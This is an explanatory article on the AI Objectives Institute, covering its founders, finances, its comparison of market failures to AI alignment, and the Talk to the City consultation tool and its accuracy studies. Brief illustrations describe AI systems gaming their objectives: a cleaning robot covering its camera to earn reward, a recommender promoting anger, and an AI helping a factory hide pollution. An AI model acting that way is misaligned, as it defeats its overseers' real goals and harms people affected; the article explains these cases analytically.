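# The AI Objectives Institute: using AI to improve institutions and collective decisions

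## What is the AI Objectives Institute, and who has led it?

The AI Objectives Institute is a small American nonprofit that does research and builds software involving artificial intelligence, markets and government. Peter Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist known for his work on internet privacy and security, founded it in 2021 with Brittney Gallagher. The institute's central claim is that markets and bureaucracies are powerful systems that, like AI, can end up pursuing the wrong thing. It argues that people could use AI to notice and correct this. Its stated purpose, according to its home page, is to harness large-scale systems, "including AI, markets, and bureaucracies", for humanity's benefit.

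The claim rests on a comparison between AI and institutions, and a reader needs five terms from AI research and economics to follow it.

Model alignment means getting an AI system to pursue its intended goal. Suppose a video company trains its recommendation software to keep people watching, on the assumption that people watch what they enjoy. The software may come to favour videos that make people angry, because angry people also keep watching and the training rewards that just the same. The Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research centre in Berkeley, warns that people cannot predict the solutions more capable systems will find, and that some could do irreversible harm.

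Institutional alignment means getting markets, firms, governments and other organisations to serve the people they affect. A hospital, for example, is meant to make patients well. But if its income depends on how many procedures it performs, it will tend to perform more of them, including some that patients do not need, even if all its doctors mean well.

An objective function is the quantity that a system's choices tend to increase, whether or not anyone chose it. In AI training, it is usually a formula that engineers write to score the model, and an algorithm adjusts the model to raise that score. Institutions rarely have such an explicit objective. Payment rules and the yearly budget round can lead a hospital to maximise procedures, for example, even if nobody there decided to.

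Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, exam results show a lot about a school until its funding depends on them. Teachers then drill pupils for the exam, and the results show less about what the pupils know.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and isn't included in its price. A driver pays for petrol but not for the asthma of people who live beside the road, so the driver and the seller can both be happy with a sale that leaves the neighbourhood worse off.

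### Peter Eckersley and the founding

Eckersley came to these questions late. From 2006 to 2018 he worked at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights organisation in San Francisco, where he became chief computer scientist. In 2012 he co-founded Let's Encrypt, which gives website owners free certificates, the digital credentials that let a browser set up a secure connection. By September 2022 the service had validated certificates for more than 290 million domains. The project addressed something close to an externality, since site owners had previously borne the cost and trouble of a certificate while much of the benefit went to visitors.

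Around 2018, Eckersley turned to AI and left the foundation to become the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, which brings together technology companies and civil society groups. He stayed until 2020. He was also a visiting senior fellow at OpenAI. Most of his policy work concerned AI in settings where mistakes have serious consequences, such as self-driving vehicles, military systems and predicting who will reoffend. In a remembrance of him, The Markup describes his report on software that assigns risk scores to people in the criminal justice system. He set ten minimum requirements for such tools, including tests for discrimination, and also asked whether anyone should use them at all. He then built an institute around questions like this one, about what a tool is for.

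On his homepage, Peter Eckersley described the institute as a new organisation for work on AI and "transformations of capitalism". When a critic on an internet forum accused the institute of having a political agenda, Eckersley replied that the group was trying hard not to have one and wanted input from people of other political persuasions. He thought the founders had most likely explained themselves badly, but he allowed that the critic might have sound objections.

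The AI Objectives Institute was founded in 2021. Cause IQ's *Ai Objectives Institute*, a profile drawn from American tax filings, gives that year, and the institute filed a return covering 2021 that includes officers, salaries and donations. The donation site Every.org, on its page *Ai Objectives Institute*, dates the institute's nonprofit status to 2024, which can at most refer to a step in its tax status.

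The institute was tiny at first. According to Cause IQ, it had two employees in 2021, took in $436,501, nearly all of it in donations, and spent $85,689. Eckersley was president and chief science officer and was paid $57,750. Gallagher was secretary and was paid $14,583. Timothy Telleen-Lawton, the treasurer, and Anders Sandberg, the vice president and a researcher known for his work on the long-term future, were unpaid. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, contributed $35,063 in general sponsorship.

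Eckersley died in San Francisco on 2 September 2022, before the institute's public launch. He was 44 and died of complications from treatment for colon cancer. He had asked Deger Turan to take over as president.

### Deger Turan's presidency

Turan was an AI entrepreneur with a background in measuring public opinion. The institute introduced itself to the public in March 2023 with a profile in WIRED. *AI Objectives Institute looks to course correct AI development* (2023), a short news item on that profile from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the aim as steering AI away from "single-minded, destructive forces" without holding back its progress. It lists the climate crisis, income inequality and "rampant nationalism" as examples of such forces. These all come from human institutions, so the comparison between AI and institutions was part of the institute's public case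 from the launch. The institute made that case at length in a whitepaper the same year.

In an early post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the AI Objectives Institute described its strategy as differential technological development, which means speeding up protective and beneficial technologies relative to risky ones. The institute said it chose this strategy for practical reasons. The strategy can work without an accurate forecast of what a technology will do, people can apply it at any stage of development, and it does not require anyone to fight existing incentives directly. The last reason suits a group with a few employees and no power to regulate. It also limits the strategy, because much of the institute's argument concerns faulty incentives, so the institute presents the strategy as a complement to efforts to change them.

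The same post lays out three lines of research. Sociotechnical alignment covers ways of developing AI that keep both institutions and AI systems governable. Scalable coordination is the search for ways to let many more people deliberate and cooperate. Work on human autonomy concerns people's capacity to know what they want and to resist being misled. The institute said it would not try to make AI models more capable. It also had no plans to work on model alignment or interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), except where these were relevant to how AI fits into society. It called alignment and interpretability work essential but left it to others.

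Several projects began while Turan was president, but only Talk to the City lasted. It turns large numbers of free-text responses into a report of topics, claims and quotations. The project suited Turan, who had spent his career finding out what people think. Its design dates from February 2023.

Another, the Open Agency Architecture, was a collaboration with the researcher known as Davidad. It is a scheme for bringing very capable AI into an institution piece by piece. Separate components, each a person or an AI system with a narrow task, work on a problem, and people oversee the points where the components connect. This limits the damage a faulty component can do and lets the institution replace it without rebuilding the rest. The institute planned a prototype, which would first test whether a modular system could equal or beat a single large model in a restricted learning environment.

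A more theoretical planned paper, on "beneficial deployment", would treat the adoption of new technology as a game played over many rounds. In each round a civilisation uses some of its capabilities, which increases or reduces its autonomy in later rounds, including its ability to use the next capabilities responsibly. The practical aim was to find properties of the world worth protecting because so much else depends on them. The institute's example was justified confidence that the information people get from algorithms is usually true. Without that confidence, people find it harder to judge any later technology.

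Two smaller projects were for individuals. Mindful Mirror, later renamed Moral Mirror, was a journaling chatbot to help people reflect on what they want. Lucid Lens was intended to help people recognise machine-made or manipulative content online. The chatbot received grant money, but neither project seems to have become a lasting product, and Talk to the City became the institute's main tool.

The money for this work came largely from philanthropy concerned with catastrophic risk. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* records $492,000 in general support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in its first round of 2023. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplied the money, and another charity, the Goodly Institute, received it on the AI Objectives Institute's behalf. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published a recommended grant of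 $500,000. Its *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) states that the grant is to support Talk to the City and Moral Mirror.

The AI Objectives Institute argued that funders worried about human extinction had reason to support its tools for public consultation and journaling. It reasoned that everyone gains from a lower risk of extinction, so a failure to lower that risk is a failure of coordination, which better public deliberation should make less likely. The link between consultation software and lower risk is very indirect, and the institute offered no measurements to support its expectation.

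In 2024 Turan left to become chief executive of Metaculus, an online platform where people forecast future events. The institute had already been working with Metaculus on using language models to help people deliberate about AI forecasts. Turan kept a connection with the institute. Impala's *Ai Objectives Institute*, a profile compiled for grantmakers, lists him on the board with Gallagher and Colleen McKenzie, and he has since co-written papers on institutional alignment.

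### The institute since 2024

McKenzie, the executive director, has been the institute's leading figure since Turan left and still appears to lead it. She was already prominent before his departure. The institute's *Process Card* for Talk to the City, last updated in May 2024, lists her first in a team of seven and as the contact for questions. Gallagher, also on that team, has been involved since the institute's founding.

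The institute's finances have grown substantially since 2021. The 2021 figures below come from Cause IQ, and the 2023 and 2024 figures come from Impala. Impala lists the fiscal year as starting on 1 September, so the later figures may not match calendar years.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $436,501 | $85,689 | $350,812 |
| 2023 | $1,631,766 | $907,781 | $723,985 |
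| 2024 | $1,829,928 | $1,106,174 | $723,754 |

Donations made up more than 99% of revenue in 2024. Services brought in $4,179, so the institute was not supporting itself with its software. Its funders that year included Founders Pledge and Longview Philanthropy, which both direct donors' money to charities, and again the Foresight Institute. Salaries and benefits rose by 31%, to $589,220. Reported fees to outside service providers rose from $19,862 to $481,532, but much of that increase is probably a change in bookkeeping, because spending under "other" fell by about $405,000 in the same year.

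Lucido Data's *Ai Objectives Institute*, another profile based on tax filings, lists six officers for 2024, three of them unpaid. The executive director received $163,347, somewhat below the median for that role at comparable Californian nonprofits. The institute had net assets of about $1.5 million, enough to cover roughly sixteen months at its 2024 rate of spending. That is a comfortable reserve for a small charity, but the institute depends on a handful of donors to replenish it.

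The institute has also changed how it presents itself. Around 2024 it described itself as a lab "building AI tools for coordination and deliberation", according to the P2P Foundation's *AI Objectives Institute*. By March 2026 it was calling itself a lab "decoding and realigning the incentives that determine AI futures". An older version of its longer mission text, reproduced in the Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Objectives Institute*, said human objectives would shape AI and the economy through broad public input and scalable cooperation. The current version adds "free markets" between public input and cooperation. The list of collaborators no longer includes civil society advisers but still includes economists and entrepreneurs.

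The institute's tax filings gave nearly the same purpose in 2021 and 2024, which was to make the optimising power of AI, markets and bureaucracies serve humanity. But the emphasis has moved from helping groups talk towards studying what drives the companies and markets that produce AI. The recruitment notice on the home page also suggests this shift, as it lists economists ahead of engineers and writers. Eckersley's interest in capitalism is again near the centre of the institute's work, though it is now described in language less likely to alarm people who favour markets.

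The institute now communicates with the public less often. Its entry in the newsletter directory Reletter, *AOI's Newsletter*, lists issues from September and December 2024, then one from June 2025 and one from February 2026.

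## Why does the institute treat markets and institutions as an alignment problem?

The institute argued in a February 2023 whitepaper, *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*, that markets and bureaucracies optimise for certain goals, and that some of the harm they do comes from what those goals leave out. In its view, lessons about correcting AI systems may help people correct social systems, and vice versa. It also argued that people will build AI into those social systems, so they will have to deal with both problems together.

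Eckersley outlined the first two steps of the argument in forum comments that predate the whitepaper. The AI Objectives Institute outlined the other two in its post on differential technological development, which refers readers to the whitepaper for more detail.

### The missing term

Optimising means searching for options that score higher on some measure. A market does this without anyone directing it. Firms that cheaply make what buyers want tend to grow, while others shrink or close, so the economy shifts towards whatever earns a profit. A bureaucracy can behave similarly, as when a hospital performs more procedures because its income depends on them.

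Eckersley thought that some bad outcomes of markets come from "missing components of the objective function". An externality is the simplest case.

Suppose firms make a good worth 10 a unit to buyers. Producing q units costs q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. Each unit also causes 4 in harm to outsiders, say by polluting a river. Firms expand until one more unit would cost as much as it sells for, which happens at 10 units. The goods are then worth 100, cost 50 to make and cause 40 in harm, so net welfare is 10.

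In effect, the market has maximised 10q − q²/2, which leaves out the harm of 4q. Subtracting the harm gives 10q − q²/2 − 4q, which peaks at 6 units. A tax of 4 a unit adds the missing term to firms' costs, so they cut output to 6 and welfare rises to 18. The tax payments do not change the total because they only move money from firms to the government.

Eckersley came to think that the institute's first public statements had put too much weight on this half of the argument. The other half is that attempts to correct a market can easily go wrong, often through Goodhart's law. He was thinking of taxes, subsidies and regulation, and of private schemes such as product labels and companies' environmental and social targets.

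In the same example, the tax office can tax only the harm it detects. Suppose firms can hide the harm for 1 a unit, perhaps by piping their waste to a stretch of river that nobody inspects. Hiding is cheaper than paying the tax, so they all do it and produce 9 units. The river is almost as dirty as before, the government collects nothing, and the firms have spent 9 on concealment. Welfare falls to 4.5, which is lower than it was with no tax.

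Stricter inspection can reduce welfare further. If it raises the cost of hiding the harm to 3 a unit, firms will still hide it, because the tax is 4 a unit. They produce 7 units, spend 21 on concealment, and leave society worse off than if nobody made the good. Firms start paying the tax only when hiding costs more than 4 a unit, and welfare then jumps to 18.

| Situation | Output | Value to buyers | Production cost | Outside harm | Cost of hiding | Net welfare |
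|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 10 | 100 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 |
| Tax of 4, firms pay it | 6 | 60 | 18 | 24 | 0 | 18 |
| Tax of 4, hiding costs 1 a unit | 9 | 90 | 40.5 | 36 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Tax of 4, hiding costs 3 a unit | 7 | 70 | 24.5 | 28 | 21 | −3.5 |

These figures rest on the assumptions that hiding the harm does not reduce it and that all the money spent on hiding it is wasted. They also leave out the cost of inspection.

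Eckersley called failures of this kind "deeply analogous to AI safety failures". A cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever its camera shows no mess can earn the same reward by covering the camera. The robot's designers and the tax office made the same mistake of rewarding what they could observe instead of what they wanted.

He also used the idea to explain part of the disagreement between left and right over economic policy. In his view, people start with different estimates of how often markets optimize for the wrong outcome and how often bureaucracies interfere badly. He thought both happen, and he wanted the institute to reduce both.

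### From social systems to AI and back

The third step of the institute's argument is the tentative claim that solutions to problems in technical systems "may generalize" to social systems, or the other way round. The institute planned a comparative study called Markets as Learning Optimizers to look for such solutions.

*An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares the reward that a designer sets for an AI system to a contract between an employer and a worker. No contract can cover every situation, so a worker can keep to its terms and still do something the employer never wanted. Rewards leave similar gaps, and AI researchers can draw on decades of economic research on how to deal with incomplete contracts.

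The fourth step is that the institute expects AI to affect society more directly than other technology, because it will take part in decisions that only people made before. The tax office in the example might train a model to choose which firms to inspect. If the training rewards the model for the number of violations it finds, that flawed objective may lead the office to pursue many small offences and miss the worst polluter.

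The institute concluded from this that better institutions would make better decisions about adopting AI, and that well-chosen AI would improve institutions further. Poor decisions about AI could also weaken institutions and lead to worse decisions later, and some researchers fear that people will gradually lose power as AI takes over their roles.

Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, part of a survey of AI safety research, lists the institute among efforts to align things larger or smaller than a single AI system, including markets and cultures. It estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of only five to ten full-time workers.

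### The research agenda

If AI and institutions will shape each other, the order in which new technologies arrive matters a lot. The AI Objectives Institute therefore adopted a strategy of differential technological development and sorted the technologies it wanted to speed up into three categories.

The first is safer ways of building AI, so that people can govern the systems and keep them to their intended purpose. The institute thought a small nonprofit had an advantage here. Companies competing to build larger models tend to get locked into one approach, while an organisation outside that competition can try others.

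A second category is technology that makes a population harder to harm or fool. It would help people notice threats from new technology, defend themselves and make informed decisions at critical moments. Lucid Lens and Moral Mirror are examples.

The last category, which the institute called "prefiguration", means testing on a small scale how a society might use very capable AI well. For instance, a city could let an AI system help plan its bus routes while letting residents reverse the decisions. The experience might be useful later, when the systems are more powerful and mistakes are harder to undo.

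The institute compared humanity to a team in an escape room, whose players have limited time and must solve puzzles, talk to one another and keep calm in a confusing place. The institute's three research avenues match these needs: sociotechnical alignment helps people solve problems, scalable coordination helps them cooperate, and human autonomy keeps their judgment intact. Talk to the City was the main coordination project.

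This agenda depends on the belief that useful work on today's AI will also help with the far more capable AI of the future. The institute expected a "natural continuity" between the two but conceded that the relationship could be complex and unexpected. That concession is large, because building a tool that helps a city council understand its residents may teach researchers little about controlling a system that can outwit people.

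The Open Agency Architecture, a plan for bringing AI into institutions piece by piece, was the institute's most direct attempt to close this gap. In a benefits office built this way, one AI system might read each claim, another might check it against the rules, and an official might see both results before deciding. The institute wanted to publish an open-source blueprint that would let institutions adopt better methods of governance the same way they adopt better AI.

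The design relies on the people who oversee the connections. If the official cannot tell a good legal analysis from a plausible bad one, the checkpoint offers little protection. Parts that work well alone can also fail when combined, for example if the second system uses an incorrect summary from the first. The institute's post gives no results from the planned prototype.

### Using markets to govern AI

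Eckersley wanted an "algorithmic approach" to whether and how to add the incentives that markets lack. He did not want to dismantle markets themselves. *AI Governance through Markets*, a January 2025 paper, applies similar thinking to AI companies. It covers insurance, auditing, procurement and due diligence, all of which could make unsafe AI more expensive for the company that develops it.

Insurance comes closest to the tax in the example. A developer that might have to pay for damage can buy cover, and the insurer will charge more if the system looks dangerous, which gives the developer a reason to make it safer. The insurer also has its own money at stake when it estimates the harm. But a developer needs cover only for harm that a court would make it pay for. Insurers also set prices using past claims, and there are few for new kinds of AI. Nor can a premium fully reflect a disaster that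 would bankrupt the insurer.

Auditors check what a developer claims about its system, so that customers, investors and insurers can tell careful companies from careless ones. In the pollution example, an audit makes harm more expensive to hide, so a weak audit may also lead companies to spend more on looking safe without making them any safer. The developer often chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient.

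Procurement means purchasing by organisations. A government or a large company can refuse to buy AI systems that fail its safety requirements, often without waiting for a new law. A developer that meets the requirements for one big customer may also find it simplest to meet them for everyone. This works less well when the buyer has few suppliers to choose from, since a ministry that needs something only two companies sell cannot easily turn both down.

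Investors examine a company before putting money into it, a process called due diligence. If they expect unsafe AI to bring lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, they will demand better terms from a careless developer, which raises its cost of capital. However, they are looking for losses to the company, so harm to others, such as the polluted river, matters to them only if somebody can make the company pay for it.

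Most of these mechanisms therefore work best where the law already holds developers responsible for harm. Insurers can pass the cost of a risk on to developers, and developers can pass it on to investors, but there will rarely be a cost to pass on if the victims have no legal claim. These measures could add a good deal to regulation but not replace it.

### The charge of a political agenda

The institute's interest in changing capitalism made some people in AI safety suspicious. In *Zvi’s Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote about a round of grants he had helped allocate before the whitepaper appeared. The AI Objectives Institute, which had applied through the Foresight Institute, was the only organisation funded in that round that he considered an active negative.

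He objected strongly to the grant. The panel's original rules let any member keep a grant off the public list of endorsements, and he would have used that right if the panel had not unanimously given it up. Some other members worried, less strongly, that political causes would damage the reputation of AI safety.

Mowshowitz placed the institute among groups whose main fear is that AI will be too capitalist or not democratic enough. He believed advanced AI could be catastrophic no matter who controlled it, so he considered the focus on control a harmful distraction. He also thought the institute's people were wrong about important things and should not gain influence. He granted that some of its research, on getting AI to do what people actually want, was worthwhile. He chose not to argue the case at length and only sketched his reasons.

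Eckersley responded to the charge of a political agenda by saying that the institute would try not to take strong positions on which goals society should pursue. He said it might take positions, carefully, on how society should choose its economic goals.

This answer helps, but the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In the pollution example, somebody has to value the harm at 4. People who swim in the river will suggest a higher figure than people who work in the factory, and the tax depends on whose figure is used. Eckersley partly acknowledged this problem when he described some market outcomes as bad "on some people's preferences".

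Another forum user thought the trouble was partly presentation, because readers who hear that capitalism could be improved may suspect a hidden plan to replace it. The book *Inadequate Equilibria* also argued that capitalism falls short, but the commenter thought it had escaped suspicion because it used the vocabulary of academic economics.

There is also a case for being openly political and dropping the comparison with AI. *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (Schneier on Security, 2026) argues that AI is worsening existing problems with capitalism, and that reformers should treat these separately from the technology. It proposes stronger antitrust enforcement, adequate taxes on profits, and making companies pay the energy and environmental costs of developing AI, among other measures. The last proposal would make companies account for costs they now leave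 out. It needs no theory of alignment, so the analogy is useful only if it offers something that ordinary economics does not.

### How far the analogy holds

One of Eckersley's readers objected that a market has no source code, and so no place where anyone can set or change its objective. In this commenter's view, a market is a group of people making voluntary trades for their own reasons, and bad outcomes arise because they can get stuck in a situation they would all like to leave. For example, two fishing fleets might both earn more in the long run if both caught less, yet each gains by catching more whatever the other does. The commenter noted that economists have written a great deal about the failures of markets and governments, and asked how the institute's approach compared.

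The criticism is right about causes. Saying that a term is missing describes what is wrong with an outcome but does not explain why it persists. The fishing fleets know that they are emptying the sea. They need an agreement they can enforce, and economics and game theory have more to offer on that than AI research does.

The lack of a designer is a weaker objection. The factories in the pollution example maximise 10q − q²/2 even though nobody wrote the formula down. Engineers do write the reward for an AI system, but *An Economy of AI Agents* points out that they cannot be sure what the trained system optimises.

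A deeper problem is that a real market may not have a single objective. The pollution example is easy to sum because it has only one good and measures everything in money. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth’s claims about markets* considers traders with different tastes and holdings. Whether their market as a whole accepts an offer depends on its hidden internal state as well as its prices. Two towns could have the same prices for tea and coffee, but only one might accept a large swap of tea for coffee, because different people own the stocks. Such a market can still be efficient in the limited sense that outsiders find it very hard to make easy money from it, but that efficiency does not imply the market has a single objective.

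A different commenter worried that AI researchers who took the comparison too seriously would use only the methods that work on markets and give up the advantages of studying AI. Anyone who wants to improve an economy has to treat the people in it as black boxes, whereas researchers can study an AI system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. They can also copy the system and put each copy in exactly the same situation, which is impossible with a person, who will at least remember the first time. The commenter found it more plausible that alignment research could improve capitalism, but admitted to knowing much less about that.

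This is a good reason not to base model alignment on economics, but that was never the institute's main work. The objection is also weaker when AI systems from many companies deal with one another. A firm can examine its own model but usually not a competitor's, so it has to rely on contracts, reputation and law, much as it does with people.

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, which concerns whether an AI system achieves its operator's goals, from social alignment, which concerns its effects on everyone else. If one of the factories used an AI system to find the cheapest way to hide its pollution, and the system succeeded, the system would be directly aligned but socially misaligned.

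Better engineering can improve direct alignment, but it will not settle a conflict between the factory and the people downstream, and it may even help the factory win. Korinek and Balwit argue that social alignment generally needs outside intervention through norms, laws, markets and the design of the systems themselves. The institute's comparison is strongest here, because a regulator trying to restrain the factory's AI faces the same missing terms and evasion as one trying to restrain the factory. The comparison is much less useful to an engineer trying to find out what a model will do.

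## How does Talk to the City work, and how accurate is it?

Talk to the City is the institute's open-source consultation tool. It is meant to help a group work out what its members think, where they differ and what matters to them, a process called collective sensemaking.

An opinion poll can reach thousands of people, but its questions are narrow and it records little about why people answer as they do. Focus groups and long interviews reveal those reasons, but analysts can read only so many transcripts. Turan and McKenzie (2024) argue in *How Can AI Be Used to Inform Policymaking?* that language models ease this constraint because they can process long free-text answers quickly and cheaply.

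Anders Sandberg, the institute's first vice president, recalled that Eckersley thought of Talk to the City while the two were discussing how AI could find out what large populations want. Hirokazu Nishio quotes the remark in his notes on the tool, also titled *Talk to the City*.

### From responses to a report

Suppose a council asks passengers how it could improve the buses, and three people reply.

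- A shop worker writes: "The 12 is late most mornings, and I have had two warnings at work because of it."
- A nurse writes: "Please run buses after ten. I finish at eleven and walk home along the ring road."
- A carer writes: "The 12 never comes on time. The ramp was broken twice last week, so my mother couldn't get her wheelchair on."

The council puts the replies in a spreadsheet, one per row, and uploads it. Speech-recognition software first transcribes any interviews or meetings. The council can also edit the prompts, the written instructions for the language model at each step, for example to suggest themes, limit the number of topics or ask for longer quotations.

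The model first reads all the replies together and drafts a list of topics and subtopics. Here it might list "Service", with the subtopics "Punctuality" and "Evening hours", and "Access", with the subtopic "Wheelchairs".

It then goes through the replies one at a time and extracts claims, which are short statements of what each person thinks. It gets one claim each from the shop worker's and the nurse's replies, and two from the carer's, one about lateness and one about ramps. The model files each claim under a subtopic and attaches the words it came from.

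Next, the model compares the claims within each subtopic and merges those that mean the same thing. The shop worker and the carer both complain that the 12 is late, so their claims become one, with both quotations attached. Finally, the software puts the topics with the most claims first, adds summaries and charts, and publishes the report.

| Topic | Subtopic | Claim | Linked quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
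| Service | Punctuality | The number 12 is often late | "The 12 is late most mornings"; "The 12 never comes on time" |
| Service | Evening hours | Buses should run later in the evening | "Please run buses after ten" |
| Access | Wheelchairs | Wheelchair ramps should work reliably | "The ramp was broken twice last week" |

The links let a reader check each claim against what somebody said. When the source is a video, they lead to the moment the person said it. But even this small report leaves out the shop worker's warnings and the nurse's walk home, because the claims don't mention them and the quotations stop too soon. The broken ramp comes last because only one person raised it, although it kept a passenger off the bus altogether.

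### The map and the tree

The early version worked in a different order. It first extracted claims and turned each one into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that claims with similar meanings got similar numbers. Software then grouped similar claims and plotted each claim as a dot on a flat map. Finally, a language model named the groups. moda's *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, a transcript from Taiwan's digital ministry, records Turan explaining that the model looked for what was distinctive about each group as well as its common theme. Otherwise, every group in a consultation about AI might get a label about AI.

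A map like this can mislead by placing opposing statements side by side. "Buses should run after ten" and "Buses should not run after ten" may land close together because they share a subject and nearly all their words. Reducing long lists of numbers to two dimensions also distorts distances, so a gap between two groups may mean little.

Users of the early version could also chat with a language model that had been given a group's statements and answered questions on the group's behalf. Someone could ask the late-night passengers about fares, for example, and get a fluent answer even if none of them had mentioned fares. Turan doubted that such a chatbot would represent a community accurately. He thought it more useful as a research aid, for instance to look for points where two groups disagree.

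The later version replaced the map with the tree of topics shown in the bus example. A tree is easier to read and check, but the model chooses the categories before it sorts the claims. A view that fits none of them may end up in the wrong category or disappear. The person who edits the prompts also has some control over which themes stand out.

Merging comments can also distort their meaning. At a series of workshops in Taiwan, one participant asked whether smart wheelchairs would mean fewer hospital trips for patients, and another asked whether technology would reduce the number of people who accompany patients. The model combined these into a claim that technology may reduce how often caregivers visit the hospital. Turan and McKenzie found that asking the model for fewer topics made such mixing more likely, while allowing more topics made the report long and repetitive.

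They also worried that alignment training, which teaches models to avoid offensive language, might lead a model to soften opinions that people expressed harshly. A report on a public consultation has to include those opinions accurately.

By September 2025, the code repository for *Talk to the City* described a web service that sorts claims into a nested tree. The service accepts a simple spreadsheet and stores finished reports online, and anyone with the technical skill can run their own copy. In 2024, the AI Objectives Institute had listed other features, including counts of how many people discussed each topic and suggested reasons for major disagreements. Participants who want to respond to one another have to do so elsewhere, because the tool does not host discussions.

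### The Michigan evaluation

The institute's most detailed accuracy check used interviews with twelve people in Michigan, ten of whom had been in prison. The institute worked with Silent Cry, a nonprofit that supports formerly incarcerated people and their families. Nishio notes in *Using AI to Give People a Voice* that the interviews took place over video calls in July and August 2023 and produced about eight hours of footage. Participants agreed to have their names and interviews published, and to let the institute send anonymised transcripts to OpenAI.

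Versions of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, extracted 529 claims. The participants reviewed the claims drawn from their interviews and flagged 26 of them, or 4.91% of the total. The institute corrected seven that were inaccurate and four that were under the wrong topic. It deleted the other fifteen, which were duplicates or claims that people wanted removed for other reasons. The institute calls the share of claims it deleted, 2.84%, the "revised error rate", but this figure does not measure mistakes left in the final report.

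The participants were good judges of whether a claim matched what they had meant, and they found no invented claims. Only 1.3% of the claims were inaccurate in the narrow sense. But six people flagged 26 of their 304 claims (8.6%), while the other six flagged none of their 225. The model may have handled the second group's interviews better, or that group may have read the results less closely.

In a broader but less favorable estimate from May 2024, the institute reported that up to 10% of the claims in its reports so far were redundant or misplaced. It said that analyzing about 100 paragraph-long responses usually cost under $10, far less than a team of analysts would cost. These figures are for 2024 models, and newer ones may well do better.

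The larger weakness of the Michigan check is that it covered only the claims the model had extracted. One woman described leaving prison, failing to find housing and moving into an abandoned house because she felt safer there than on the street. She repaired it over several years, and the owner eventually signed it over to her. Every version of the report left this story out of the quotations on housing, and an error rate based on the extracted claims could not have revealed the omission.

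### Finding what the model leaves out

Researchers separate these two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of what a system reports that is correct, and recall is the share of what it should have reported that it did report. If the model had missed the broken ramp in the bus example, its remaining claims could all still have been correct, giving it perfect precision, but the report would have left out the wheelchair user.

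British government departments have measured recall for similar tools. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compared the themes that AI found with those that human analysts found independently. Across 11 consultation questions, the AI found about 75% of the analysts' themes. In live consultations the figure was 90%, but reviewers there started from the AI's list, which may have influenced what they looked for. The department continued to require human review of the themes.

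Another British tool, Consult, assigns each response to themes that officials have approved. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) tested it on a consultation about disability benefits. It used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If a reviewer finds two themes in the carer's reply and the AI finds only one of them, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is about 0.67. Consult's F1 score was 0.816 against a human reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 against each other. This comparison favours Consult because the reviewers saw its answers first and then edited them. Suppose Consult assigns one theme, and two reviewers each keep it and add a different second theme. Each reviewer then has an F1 of 0.67 with Consult but only 0.5 with the other reviewer. The result therefore does not show that Consult matches a person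 who works without seeing its answers. Reviewers also added almost three times as many theme labels as they removed, so Consult's main fault was missing themes.

Omissions matter most if they repeatedly affect the same people. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 for each of ten questions. The researchers gathered another 1,000 opinions on each of two of those questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes life. They asked these additional participants whether their view differed from most Americans' views, then scored how well each summary covered each opinion, from 0 to 1.

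All the models represented self-described minority opinions less well than other opinions. The gap reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI, while the best and worst models' overall scores differed by 0.07. The researchers also used software to find opinions with unusual content. Most of these came from people outside the self-described minority, but the summaries generally covered them less well too. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed almost no gap, so small numbers alone do not explain the gap for minority opinions.

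The researchers also found that summary quality improved as they supplied more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off. Both findings depend on an AI judge that the researchers trained on 3,600 human assessments and tested on another 900. The judge agreed with people better than ordinary language models did, but its correlation with human judgments was only about 0.48, so the small gaps are less certain than the general pattern.

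*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes earlier work with similar results, in which summaries could suppress minority views even when their overall meaning changed little. One remedy is to have the model count how often each opinion occurs before it writes the summary, though this works less reliably with small models.

It is less clear whether the order of the responses matters. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) cites evidence that models use long inputs unevenly and can neglect the middle. The 18-model study found no meaningful effect of order, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites that study as evidence that order matters.

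Talk to the City is partly protected against these problems because it extracts claims from each response separately, whereas in most of the studies of summaries, a model condensed many opinions into one text. A lone complaint about a ramp therefore has a good chance of becoming a claim. The risk is greater when the model drafts the topic list and writes the summaries, because both steps condense many views at once. Even if a rare view is kept, it may appear at the bottom of a long page.

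A summary can't include the views of people who never replied. The institute assumes that whoever runs a consultation can survey a representative sample. If the council advertises its bus survey only on its website, it will hear less from people who rarely go online, and even a perfectly accurate report of the replies will have the same bias.

### Recursive Public and Taiwan

Recursive Public was a 2023 experiment in letting the public help set the agenda for AI. It built on vTaiwan, which channels public input into Taiwan's politics. According to *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), the organisers used a language model to summarise the discussions, then used Talk to the City to map similar arguments near one another. Because the data came from Polis, a survey tool in which people vote on short statements, readers could also filter the arguments by level of agreement. The AI Objectives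 Institute's product page for Talk to the City presents the result as a report on priorities in AI deployment, and doesn't mention any decision that the report changed.

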